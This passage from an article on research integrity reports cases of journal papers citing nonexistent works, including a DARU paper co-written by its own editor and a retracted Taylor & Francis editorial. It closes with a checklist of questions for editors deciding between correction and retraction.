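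The last two papers in the table also had editors of their journals among their authors. Mohammad Abdollahi, editor-in-chief of the *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences*, was the last author of an article in that journal criticising PubPeer. Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025) reports that the article cited nonexistent articles attributed to well-known critics of bad research, including one attributed to Retraction Watch cofounder Ivan Oransky. Abdollahi said that he had been "blind to the submission process" and that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes.

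The journal added an editor's note six days after publication, promising to act after further investigation. Almost a year later, it had not updated the article, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026).

The *Journal of Further and Higher Education* published an editorial on academic freedom by its two editors and deputy editor in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* (2026) described the faulty references that September, when the publisher, Taylor & Francis, was already investigating. The publisher asked the authors for details to verify the references, but their answers did not resolve its concerns, and it retracted the editorial on 12 November, as Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references*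 (2026) reports.

The faults in the two papers were of similar scale, so the different outcomes probably have more to do with who made the decision. Taylor & Francis decided for itself. Springer publishes *DARU* on behalf of Tehran University of Medical Sciences, and a Springer Nature director said the case was complex partly because an outside party owns the journal. Whatever the contract between publisher and owner, an editor should not decide whether their own paper is corrected or retracted.

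### Telling the people named

On 31 March 2026, the editor-in-chief of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard, to say that an article in the journal had falsely cited her. She was one of six scholars it had falsely cited. The editor apologised and told her that the journal had retracted the article, according to Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026).

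Richardson appreciated the message and suspects that most hallucinated citations are never discovered. Writing to the people named in a reference takes little effort and can also help before an editor decides between correction and retraction. A researcher can tell the editor in one line whether they wrote a paper, and may recognise the real work behind a garbled entry, as Cabanac did.

### Questions for an editor

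An editor who learns of a possible fabricated reference in a published paper could work through these questions in order:

1. Does the cited work exist? Search for it by hand, then ask the authors for a copy and the named researchers whether they wrote it. If there is a real work behind the entry and it supports the sentence, correct the entry.
2. Did anyone who would handle the case also write the paper? If so, pass it to someone at the publisher or outside it who has no stake in the outcome.
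3. Can the journal reach a decision within a few weeks? If not, publish an expression of concern and give a date for the next update. Neither Frontiers nor *DARU* gave one.
4. What is left if you delete each invented reference and every claim that depends on it? If the conclusions no longer follow, retract the paper.
5. Can the authors document how the false references got in, and produce the sources and data behind the rest? If not, retract the paper even if its conclusions do not depend on those references.
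6. Did the references serve as data, or is there evidence of deliberate invention or a paper mill? If so, inform the authors' institution, but don't delay the notice until it has finished investigating.
7. Who else needs to know? List the false references in the notice, and write to the researchers they name and to authors who have cited the paper.

A paper that passes the tests in questions 4 and 5 needs only a correction. The correction should remove or rewrite any claim that has lost its support, because deleting only the reference would leave the claim in print without a source.

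Many cases with a single false reference should take an editor about an hour, if the authors reply promptly. At that rate, one person working full time would need about a year and a half for all 2,810 papers in the audit, but many publishers would share the work. Papers that need an investigation into patient data would take much longer, so editors should start with those and with reviews whose conclusions may depend on an invented study.
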